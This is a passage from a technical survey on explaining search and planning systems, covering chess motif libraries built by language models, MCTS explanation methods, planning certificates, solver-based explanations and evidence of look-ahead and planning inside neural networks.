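Language models did badly when prompted directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and one of its motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Press and Golubev then had each language model build a library of motifs in advance, using a method they call BinProp.

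1. The language model proposes a motif as a short program.
2. The program runs on 100,000 positions in which the player to move is winning and 100,000 in which that player is losing. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.
3. BinProp keeps the motif if the gap is above one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat one with a larger gap.
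4. The language model sees the result and tries again, for 100 rounds.

To explain a move, BinProp selects up to three library motifs that fit the eight example boards and have a large gap. A language model then turns the motifs into prose.

| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
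| Average of all eight tested | 7.9% | 23.5% |

BinProp improved every language model's average score, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. It raised every score in Go and shogi. In draughts, it raised the scores of seven of the eight models but lowered Fable 5's from 35.5% to 24.1%.

The scores are still low. A program that answered yes or no at random on every board would average about 35%, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies that are each around 50%. None of the chess averages reach this level. Real motifs can do worse than random answers because they treat similar boards alike, and a motif that holds on all the good boards and all the nearby negatives scores zero. Some motifs are good despite the low averages. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best motif for each position from those offered by any of the eight language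 models, the average would have been 66%. So choosing the right motif from a library seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

The benefit of the feedback in the fourth step is less clear. In shorter runs, three of the four best language models did better when they proposed motifs without seeing earlier results. Checking motifs against the example boards clearly mattered. For one language model, selecting motifs by gap alone cut the score from 17.8% to 1.6%.

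Players have no words for some of the motifs that generalise. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. Such a motif may be true for a different reason in each position. Two-thirds of Opus 5's motifs express a single idea, and its average was almost as high, so using a simpler vocabulary may lower the average only slightly.

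Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players whether BinProp's explanation or one from direct prompting better accounted for the difference between two positions. The players chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On the questions where everyone agreed, 74.6% of responses favoured BinProp, but the confidence interval for that figure also includes 50%.

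### Descriptions that are useful but not faithful

Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish searches millions of positions and compares numbers at the ends of lines, and it may never compute anything like "the king is under pressure". That may not matter to a player who wants to improve. In another test, Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better. The sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, so good motifs can help predict an engine's preferences without describing its search.

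Sreedharan and colleagues make a similar distinction. If a person and a system are working on a plan together, it can be enough to explain why one plan is better than another, however the system found it. Telling the nurse that the robot can't cross a wet floor is useful even if the planner chose B for some other reason. But they warn that an agent may not act in line with its simulator, and an explanation drawn from the simulator could then lead people to trust the agent when they shouldn't. They also point out that explanations in the user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already believed.

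This becomes a problem when the robot goes through B because of a faulty heuristic. A program that looked for differences between the routes might report that the corridors through B are wider. That could be true, and the nurse might find it convincing, but their width played no part in the decision. She would wrongly expect the robot to choose wide corridors elsewhere, and nobody would fix the heuristic.

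A useful description must always be true of the task, but it must be faithful to the search only if someone will use it to predict or repair the planner. With a sound heuristic, one sentence can sometimes meet both requirements. For example, "Any route through the east wing costs at least 7" rules out the alternative with a lower bound, and A* left B unexplored for the same reason.

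## Using the planner's own record: search trees and proofs

Checking whether a description of a search is faithful requires a record of what the search did. A planner can make this record as it runs by saving every state it considers, the actions it tries there and the values it gives them. One can record a neural network's activations just as completely, but they are unlabeled numbers, whereas an entry in a search tree refers to something in the task, such as the robot being at B. Some planners can also produce a certificate, such as a proof that no plan costs less than the one they returned.

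### Why a complete tree is hard to read

A search of 100,000 MCTS simulations usually produces a tree of about 100,000 states. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers argued that search needed its own branch of explanation research because search programs could not explain or summarise how they reached a decision from so many possible futures. A later exploratory study, also titled *Explainable Search* (2023), found little work on the subject apart from attempts to draw the trees.

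A search tree is hard to interpret partly because of its size, but also because it doesn't record why one option did better than another. On the small hospital map, the tree shows a higher average and far more visits for A than for B, and anyone can guess why. In a game, each average combines thousands of continuations, some random and some well played, and nothing in the tree marks the few that determined the choice of move. Developers of expert systems had a similar problem decades ago. According to Čyras and colleagues, the first such programs explained a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it, which left out the program's goals and strategy.

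*Towards explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2021) suggests treating explanation as a conversation with the user. The user's questions at least narrow down which part of the tree matters.

### Checking questions against the tree

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that answers questions from minibus dispatchers. When a passenger requests a trip, MCTS simulates possible later requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. The dispatcher then picks a question template, such as "Why wasn't [passenger] assigned to [another vehicle]?", and fills in the blanks.

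The program translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. In this language, A means "on every branch", E means "on at least one branch", G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point". The formula

AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

therefore means that on every branch, at every point, the estimated arrival time is no later than the requested drop-off time plus an allowance. For a question about another vehicle, the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a fixed rule, such as its number of seats. If not, it checks whether the vehicle would be less punctual. Wherever a formula fails, the program notes by how much, and it puts the totals into a prepared text.

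The dispatcher learned from one such answer, based on about 150 simulated futures, that the passenger would arrive late about 10% of the time, by 23 minutes on average, mainly because the vehicle would make about four other stops first.

An and colleagues calculate the 10% from the states in the tree, so it is not strictly a forecast. MCTS runs more simulations on actions that look good, so the figure depends on where the search went as well as on how likely a delay is. A formula that holds throughout the tree can also fail in reality. If a mishap has a 1% chance of occurring in any one future, 150 independent simulations will miss it about 22% of the time.

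Sometimes the tree contains too little information about the vehicle the dispatcher has in mind. The program can then run more simulations from that branch before it answers, but the planner did not have those results when it made its choice. If they show that the other vehicle was better, the correct explanation of the original choice is that the planner had run too few simulations of that option.

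An and colleagues showed 82 people five dispatching decisions, each with three explanations: a map, a drawing of the search tree with its scores, and the program's text. People rated the text highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. The participants with at least a basic knowledge of MCTS, about 60% of the total, also preferred the text. They found the tree drawing less understandable than the map, and it didn't become much clearer to them over the five decisions. The study collected ratings and written comments but did not test what people had understood. The text was also the only explanation that answered a question in words, so the logic behind it may explain little of its advantage.

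In 2025 An and colleagues followed this with LogiEx, in which a language model writes the answer. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* points out that experts still have to prepare LogiEx's question types, formulas and variables for each task, and that even a small change to the task can require redoing them.

### Proven wins and losses

Nobody has prepared such formulas for most of the at least 1,400 games in Ludii, a system for playing and studying games. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) seeks explanations that work for any of them, using common additions to MCTS that collect extra statistics without game-specific knowledge.

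One addition to tree search keeps a lower and an upper bound on the result of each position, which differ until the result is proven. When the search reaches the end of a game, the result is certain, and the program uses it to update the bounds of the positions that led there. A position is a proven win if the player to move has at least one move that certainly wins, and a proven loss if every move certainly loses.

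These bounds can contradict the averages, in which case an explanation based on the averages would describe the move wrongly. In a position from the board game Breakthrough, the chosen move had an average score of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests a moderate advantage, but the search had proved that it wins. In a Connect Four position, a rejected move averaged 0.20, although the search had proved that it loses.

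Another addition records a move's average result across all simulations and its average result as a reply to the opponent's previous move. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move averaged only 0.28 overall but 0.72 as a reply. The program can use these averages to show a learner that the move is usually weak but is a strong answer here, which the ordinary tree statistics would not reveal.

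The prepared texts are less reliable where the search has proved nothing. In a position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the program describes 89 moves as a "highly likely win" but calls the position balanced. It gives the chosen move a 55% chance of winning and another move 100%, and it explains the choice by a small difference in a secondary statistic. An average of 100% usually means that the search tried a move only a few times and happened to win each time, and one of the rejected moves had just five visits. Low visit counts are probably the better explanation for the choice, but the text omits them. Kowalski and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept, without a user study, and find its texts repetitive and too technical.

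### A language model that answers from the tree

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* replaces the formulas and prepared texts with a language model, Llama 3.3. The user asks a question in their own words, and the language model identifies its type and the state, action or path it concerns. A set of rules, with a person involved, then determines whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the state in question. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks in the tree.

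The test used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. The researchers wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree. The language model correctly identified the state for 20 questions and the type of question for 18, but the action for only 15 (71.4%). The action determines which branch the planner would extend, so a mistake could lead to a well-supported answer about the wrong action. The rules correctly judged every time whether the tree had enough evidence. The researchers did not test the extra simulations separately.

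They also checked whether each answer mentioned the key evidence, such as the chosen action and its risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check, but an answer could pass by mentioning a risk even if the number was wrong.

The paper's showcase answer, to a user who asks why the agent chose Left in state 6, illustrates the problem. It gives the risk of going Down as 34.1% and, a few lines later, as 78.4%. It gives the risk of Left as 58.4% and concludes that Left was relatively safe. That argument fails if 34.1% is correct, because Left would then be much riskier than Down. The researchers criticise the answer for its length and for not discussing Up, but they don't mention the contradiction.

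If the test used FrozenLake's standard four-by-four map, the game's rules show which number is wrong. On that map, state 6 has holes to its left and right. An agent that tries to go Down slides into one of them two times in three, so the risk can't be 34.1%.

The map also shows that the agent had no reason to prefer Left to Right. Either move leads to a hole a third of the time, and otherwise to the same two squares with the same probabilities. The tree gives Left an average value of −0.733 and Right −0.761, but this difference comes from random sampling. The language model's answer presents it as a reason to choose Left. It also rejects Right for its "high" risk of 60.0%, which is only slightly above the figure for Left, again because of sampling. A better answer would have said that the two moves are equally good. The model also copied one number wrongly, although it had a complete record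 of the search.

### Proving that no plan exists

A plan is easy to check by following its steps to see whether they reach the goal, but a planner that reports that no plan exists gives no steps to follow. The organisers of the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks had no general way to check such reports. To discourage guessing, they disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

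Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, showed how a planner can prove its claim. The certificate is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. The starting state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. Any action that is possible in a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

If a set of states contains the start but no goal state, and no action leads out of the set, the planner can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, because the states reachable from the start form one.

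Suppose the hospital ward's doors are locked, the robot needs a key card to open them, and the only card is inside the ward. The certificate can be the set of all states in which the robot is outside the ward and has no card. The robot starts at the depot without a card, so the first condition holds. The goal requires it to be in the ward, so the second holds too. The robot can't enter the ward without the card or pick up the card from outside, so no action leads out of the set. The robot therefore cannot make the delivery.

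If the east wing has 200 junctions and the domain model tracks ten battery levels, this set contains more than 2,000 states, but two facts describe them all. A checking program can test each action against those two facts without going through the states one by one.

Some heuristics produce such short descriptions as a by-product. They compute which facts could ever become true if actions never undid anything. If a goal fact is not among them, the statement that all the unreachable facts are false is a certificate. For the robot, the unreachable facts are that it has the card and that it is in the ward. A planner without a heuristic would have to visit every reachable state and list them all in its certificate.

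### Proving that no plan costs less

An optimal planner's output also implies that no other plan has a lower cost. In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tested two ways to prove this. One adds a running total of costs to the task and forbids the total from reaching the cost of the plan. If a planner can prove the restricted task has no solution, the original plan is optimal.

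Proving that a plan is optimal can be far harder than finding it. In one example, a planner has to turn on *n* lights with *n* switches. With a good heuristic, it finds an optimal plan after expanding *n* states, but to prove that no shorter plan exists, it has to expand 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* states of the restricted task. For 20 lights, that is more than a million.

The other way builds up lower bounds step by step. Suppose a state has two successors. Reaching the first costs 6, and getting from there to the goal costs at least 2. Reaching the second costs 4, and getting from there to the goal costs at least 5. Any plan from that state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5.

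Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the idea of a set that the planner can't leave. Their set contains pairs of a state and the cost spent so far. On the original hospital map, it could contain these pairs:

| Where the robot is | Cost spent so far |
|---|---|
| D | 0 or more |
| A | 2 or more |
| B | 3 or more |
| W | 5 or more |

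The starting pair, with the robot at D having spent 0, is in the set. Driving to A brings the total to at least 2, and driving to B brings it to at least 3. From A the robot reaches W having spent at least 5, and from B at least 7. Driving back only adds to the total. Every action from a pair in the set therefore leads to another pair in the set. Since no pair in the set has the robot at W having spent less than 5, no plan costs less than 5.

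A* never searched beyond B, so its certificate can't list the states there. It uses the heuristic instead, which already puts any route through B at 6 or more. The planner must therefore also prove that the heuristic doesn't overestimate. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for two kinds of heuristic. They write every step as an inequality over facts that count as 1 if true and 0 if false, so a program can check the certificate using only addition, multiplication, division and rounding, without relying on A* being correct.

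The method itself still needs a proof of soundness. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* restates the paper's mathematics in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash formalised the material up to the main soundness theorem with guidance, and Claude Fable 5 formalised the rest with little help.

### What the proofs cost

The first certifying planners lost a good share of the tasks that ordinary planners could solve.

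| What the planner proves | Heuristic | Tasks solved without proofs | Certificates produced | Certificates checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan exists | Ignores undoing | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| No plan exists | Simplified task | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| No cheaper plan exists | None | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| No cheaper plan exists | Ignores undoing | 793 | 652 | 558 |

The first two rows come from Eriksson and colleagues, and the other two from the step-by-step method of Mugdan and colleagues. In both studies, planners had 30 minutes per task and the checking program another four hours. Mugdan and colleagues found that producing certificates made planning about ten times slower on average. The last row has the largest certificates because the planner needs a separate small proof for every state the heuristic led it to leave unexpanded. In both studies, checking time grew roughly in line with certificate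 size.

Dold and colleagues calculate that their method should slow A* by only a constant factor, because the logging at each search step is proportional to the work that step already does. Measurements from a solver for other optimisation problems suggest that recording a proof can add little time, while checking it can take much longer than solving the problem. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that recording proofs added 10.7% to the median running time. Checking a proof took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving the problem, and the checker could finish within ten hours for 712 of the 741 solved problems.

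The proofs showed that Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, had wrongly reported solutions as optimal nine times on four problems. Exact SCIP, a solver designed to avoid rounding errors, had done so four times. In those cases, a user who asked why no better solution existed would have received an explanation of something false.

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) notes that certificates of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the size of the task unless designed very carefully. The paper deals with plans whose actions take time and overlap. It certifies unsolvability by translating the task into another formal language, so the certificate proves something about the original task only if the translation is correct.

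A certificate also doesn't cover the step from the world to the domain model. *RPX* (2026) certifies that one version of an optimisation problem correctly reformulates another, but not that the problem was translated correctly from ordinary language. Similarly, a certificate for the hospital robot wouldn't reveal that the corridor is wet at noon.

### When a proof gives no reason

The locked ward has at least two valid certificates, one consisting of two facts and another listing more than 2,000 states. The checking program accepts both, but only the first would help the nurse. The planner's heuristic determines which one she gets, because the planner is designed only to produce a certificate that a program can check.

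Sometimes the heuristic can't provide a short certificate. Suppose the doors are open but the robot's battery is too weak for any route to the ward. A heuristic that ignores what actions undo also ignores that driving drains the battery, so it doesn't detect the problem. The planner may then have to list the states it visited, and the certificate won't include the explanation that the battery is too weak.

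Fox and colleagues already considered it extremely hard to turn such a proof into a short argument. In 2019, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues instead looked directly for a reason why a task has no plan. Their program simplifies the task by leaving facts out of the domain model, a form of abstraction. This can add plans but never remove any, so if the simplified task still has no plan, neither does the original, and the omitted facts aren't needed to explain the failure.

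For the locked ward, the program could leave out the battery and the layout of the east wing, and there would still be no plan. If it also left out the locks, there would be plans, and in all of them the robot would go through a ward door. Getting through a ward door is therefore a subgoal that every plan needs. The program puts the locks back, finds that the robot can't achieve this subgoal, and reports that there is no plan because the robot can't get through either ward door.

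This is much shorter than a list of states, and the nurse can then ask why the robot can't get a card. But it works only if she understands the subgoal's name. A task can also have several unreachable subgoals, and "the robot can't enter the ward" would be equally true but tell her nothing new.

Čyras and colleagues describe another kind of reason, in which the program lists conflicting requirements and suggests one to relax. In their example, a telecommunications company can't reroute its traffic because it has limited the number of steps in a route, and the program suggests allowing more. The goal conflicts that Fouilhé and colleagues use are also of this kind. Each conflict rests on a proof that no plan achieves all the goals in the set, but the parent who wants to cook dinner and go to the match doesn't need to see that proof.

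### Using solvers to explain learned models

Researchers also use solvers, the programs that search for plans and proofs, to explain learned models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys this work. Solvers are attractive mainly because they can give guarantees about every possible input, whereas methods such as LIME rely on a sample.

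One kind of guaranteed explanation, which Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva described in 2019, is a set of features that is enough to fix the output. If *f* is the learned model and *x* the input, a set of features *S* is sufficient when

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on the features in S

To find such a set, a program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For each feature, it uses a solver to look for an input that agrees with *x* on the other features still in the set but gets a different output. The program keeps the feature if the solver finds such an input and drops it if the solver proves that none exists. The program can't drop any feature from the final set, although trying them in a different order might have led to a smaller set.

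Suppose the hospital's neural network chose route A at ten in the morning, with a light load and little traffic. If the solver proves that the network chooses A at every hour and with every load as long as there is little traffic, then "there was little traffic" is a sufficient explanation. Like the certificate for the locked ward, this proof shows that certain changes can't lead out of a set. Here the changes are to the other features, and the set contains the inputs for which the network chooses A.

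"Every possible input" includes inputs that never occur, such as heavy traffic at three in the morning. One such case can force the program to keep a feature that makes no difference in practice. Solvers can accept extra constraints that rule these cases out, but someone has to write them. The explanation can also be as unhelpful as a long certificate. For a photograph, a sufficient set may be hundreds of scattered pixels, with a proof that none can be left out.

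Most of these problems are NP-hard, and Vidal and Ferry say scale remains an important challenge. They also report that the best solvers for problems that mix whole numbers and continuous quantities have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. In 2016, a solver could find the best small set of features for a linear prediction from up to a few thousand candidates. By 2026, a method that runs on graphics processors could handle 100,000.

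Those figures are for fitting a simple function that people can read. To explain an existing neural network, the solver has to follow every possible input through the whole network, and each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases. When a proof is infeasible, one can use an approximate explanation instead, and on smaller problems a solver can measure how far the approximation is from the best explanation.

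## Systems that combine search with neural networks

Many planners contain a neural network, and their choices depend on both the search and the network. Weld and Bansal gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example. They expected that explaining such systems would also require explaining how the search and the learned parts interact, but they did not suggest how to do this.

### How a search can overrule its network

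AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, uses MCTS but replaces the random simulations with a neural network. For each position that the search adds to its tree, the network supplies a prior, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is a prediction of the game's result. In simplified form, the search then selects the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the prior. N still counts visits, but Q now averages the network's values instead of the results of random games. The search visits moves with higher priors earlier. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

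Suppose White can either make a quiet move or sacrifice the queen. The numbers here are invented. The network gives the quiet move a prior of 0.8 and the sacrifice a prior of 0.2. It values positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and every position after the quiet move gets 0.1. The position just after the sacrifice gets −0.3, since White is about to lose a queen. But Black has to take the queen, and every position after that gets 0.9, since White can then force checkmate. With c at 1.5, an average of zero for untried moves, and one visit already counted for the starting position, the search goes as follows.

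| Simulations so far | Quiet move: visits | Quiet move: average | Sacrifice: visits | Sacrifice: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 19 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.10 | 81 | 0.89 |

The fifth simulation explores the sacrifice and returns a value of −0.3, and the search goes back to the quiet move for the next 15 simulations. The 21st explores the sacrifice again and this time continues beyond Black's capture. Every later simulation explores the sacrifice, and White plays it.

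The prior can't explain the sacrifice, because it favoured the quiet move by four to one. The visit counts don't explain it either, because the 0.9 behind them is the network's estimate, not a checkmate that the search reached. White would have played the quiet move if the network had valued the positions after the capture at 0, or if the search had stopped after 20 simulations. If the sacrifice's prior had been only 0.02, the search would not have tried it until the 79th simulation and would still have chosen the quiet move after 100. A faithful answer to "why the sacrifice?" has to mention both that the network at first favoured the quiet move and that the search continued past Black's capture and found positions that the network evaluates as nearly won.

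Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with the same design, behaves similarly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network chose the wrong move when playing without search. When they added the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network also predicted better winning chances after the correct move than after the move it had chosen.

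Leela's priors guide its search, and earlier searches also shape the priors, because training adjusts them to match those searches' visit counts. Each prior therefore partly summarizes searches that nobody can now inspect.

Stockfish has moved in the same direction. Stockfish 8, from 2016, scored positions with handwritten terms for features such as king safety and threats, so a user could follow the engine's best line to its end and look up what made the last position good. Stockfish 18, the version that Press and Golubev used, scores positions with a neural network. The user can still follow the line but can't look up the reasons for the final score.

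### Looking for a search inside a network

Leela's network plays strongly even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass. It may do this by recognising patterns, or it may have learned to work through future moves internally. If it has, part of the search that needs explaining happens inside the network and is not recorded in a search tree.

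Researchers look for such hidden look-ahead with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier, much like the ones behind concept vectors, trained to read something from a network's activations, such as a future move. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, and if the same probe fails on an untrained network, the probe can't have worked out the answer by itself. The network may still not use the information, so researchers also intervene by changing some activations partway through the calculation and checking whether the output changes. An intervention can show that those activations affect the output, but it doesn't show what they represent, so the two methods are most convincing together.

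*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used both on Leela's network. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook's move, its activations for h4 should affect whether it finds the knight's move.

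For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, in a way that changed the network's choice but made little difference to the weaker version. They then copied one square's activations from the altered board into the calculation for the original board and measured the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct move. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

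Jenner and colleagues found that much of this information passes through one attention head, a component that moves information between squares. The head often carries it from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the destination square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

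This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues tested only difficult puzzles that it solves, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the signal was weak by then. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares them. He does not rule out that these results come from sophisticated pattern matching.

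Even if the look-ahead is real, it may not decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In their 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move at an earlier layer, but the final layers changed it. The look-ahead still worked on these puzzles, but something else overrode it. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on them, and a probe could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved.

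Most of the dropped moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They ran these causal tests on only one network, but the result shows a risk in explaining a move from look-ahead alone. Someone who found the look-ahead in one of these positions and looked no further would have given a convincing explanation of a move that the network did not play.

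### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Plans are easier to inspect in networks that play Sokoban, because researchers can draw them on the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned by trial and error, without a domain model or search program. The network has three layers and repeats its calculation three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. A probe used these to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction.

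The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network improved its plan during those steps.

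They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

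| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route: probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route: random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route: probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route: random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random vectors, so the network does seem to act on these plans. But the random vectors still sent the player the long way round in about three levels out of ten. Without that comparison, a success rate such as 56.2% would look like stronger evidence than it is.

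Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan in a network of the same design without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high activation means that the player or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

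Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results support this more strongly for player movements than for box movements. When they tried to change the network's action, editing the channels for player movements worked 53.2% of the time, while using a probe worked 20.7% of the time. For box movements, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%.

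Their account of how the network builds a plan is more valuable, because they took it from the weights. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network could then solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The second half of Weld and Bansal's test is whether an explanation lets people adjust a system's behaviour, and few explanations of a neural network have allowed such precise adjustment.

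The same analysis shows that a true statement about a plan can fail to identify its cause. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but no activation represents a route's length. The network takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect the box to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network choose a longer one. "Because it is shorter" would justify most of the network's choices without describing how it made them, just as the cost of 7 justified the hospital robot's route although A* never calculated that cost.

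### When a network writes its search down

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make probes unnecessary. If the text describes a search, a program can check each step.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with A*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch to find routes through 30×30 mazes. The networks had about 380 million weights. Each training example contained a maze, a record of A* solving it, and the resulting route. The record listed every cell that A* opened or closed, with its g and h. At test time, the network wrote its own record and then a route. A checking program replayed the record and rejected it for errors such as opening a cell inside a wall or closing one that was not on the open list.

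Valmeekam and colleagues trained other networks on the same mazes, but paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. They trained one more network without records. Finally, they trained the networks that wrote records further with a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Mazes | Records in training | Correct routes | Of these, valid record | Correct routes after reinforcement | Of these, valid record |
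|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

With swapped records, the written search doesn't explain why the network chose its route, because it describes a different maze. Yet the network that wrote it got 83.3% of routes correct, compared with 10.0% for the network that wrote no record. As an explanation, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. Another possible reason is that writing any long text gives a network more steps of calculation before it answers.

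Results were more mixed for the networks trained on correct records. On mazes without loops, nearly every correct route came with a valid search. But in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of correct routes came with one. On mazes with loops, reinforcement learning greatly improved the routes but made the records much worse. This is probably because such training usually rewards the final answer regardless of the text before it, as *Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, points out.

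The length of a network's reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how hard a problem was, though people often treat it as one. For the network trained on mazes without loops, the length of its records had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of work A* needed on similar mazes, but only 0.02 on mazes with loops.

A valid record isn't necessarily faithful. The network could write a perfect A* search and still find its route in some other way, or write a flawed search and rely on the correct parts. The checking program tests only validity. But a record of a search through a different maze can't explain the route.

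### Evidence that written reasoning is informative

The content of written reasoning matters more in some tasks than in these mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small networks on problems of up to 15 steps and tested them on longer ones. They tried correct reasoning, swapped reasoning, and solutions with the words of the opening sentences scrambled. A network that always answered zero would score about 15%.

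| Reasoning in training | Up to 15 steps | 20 steps | 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

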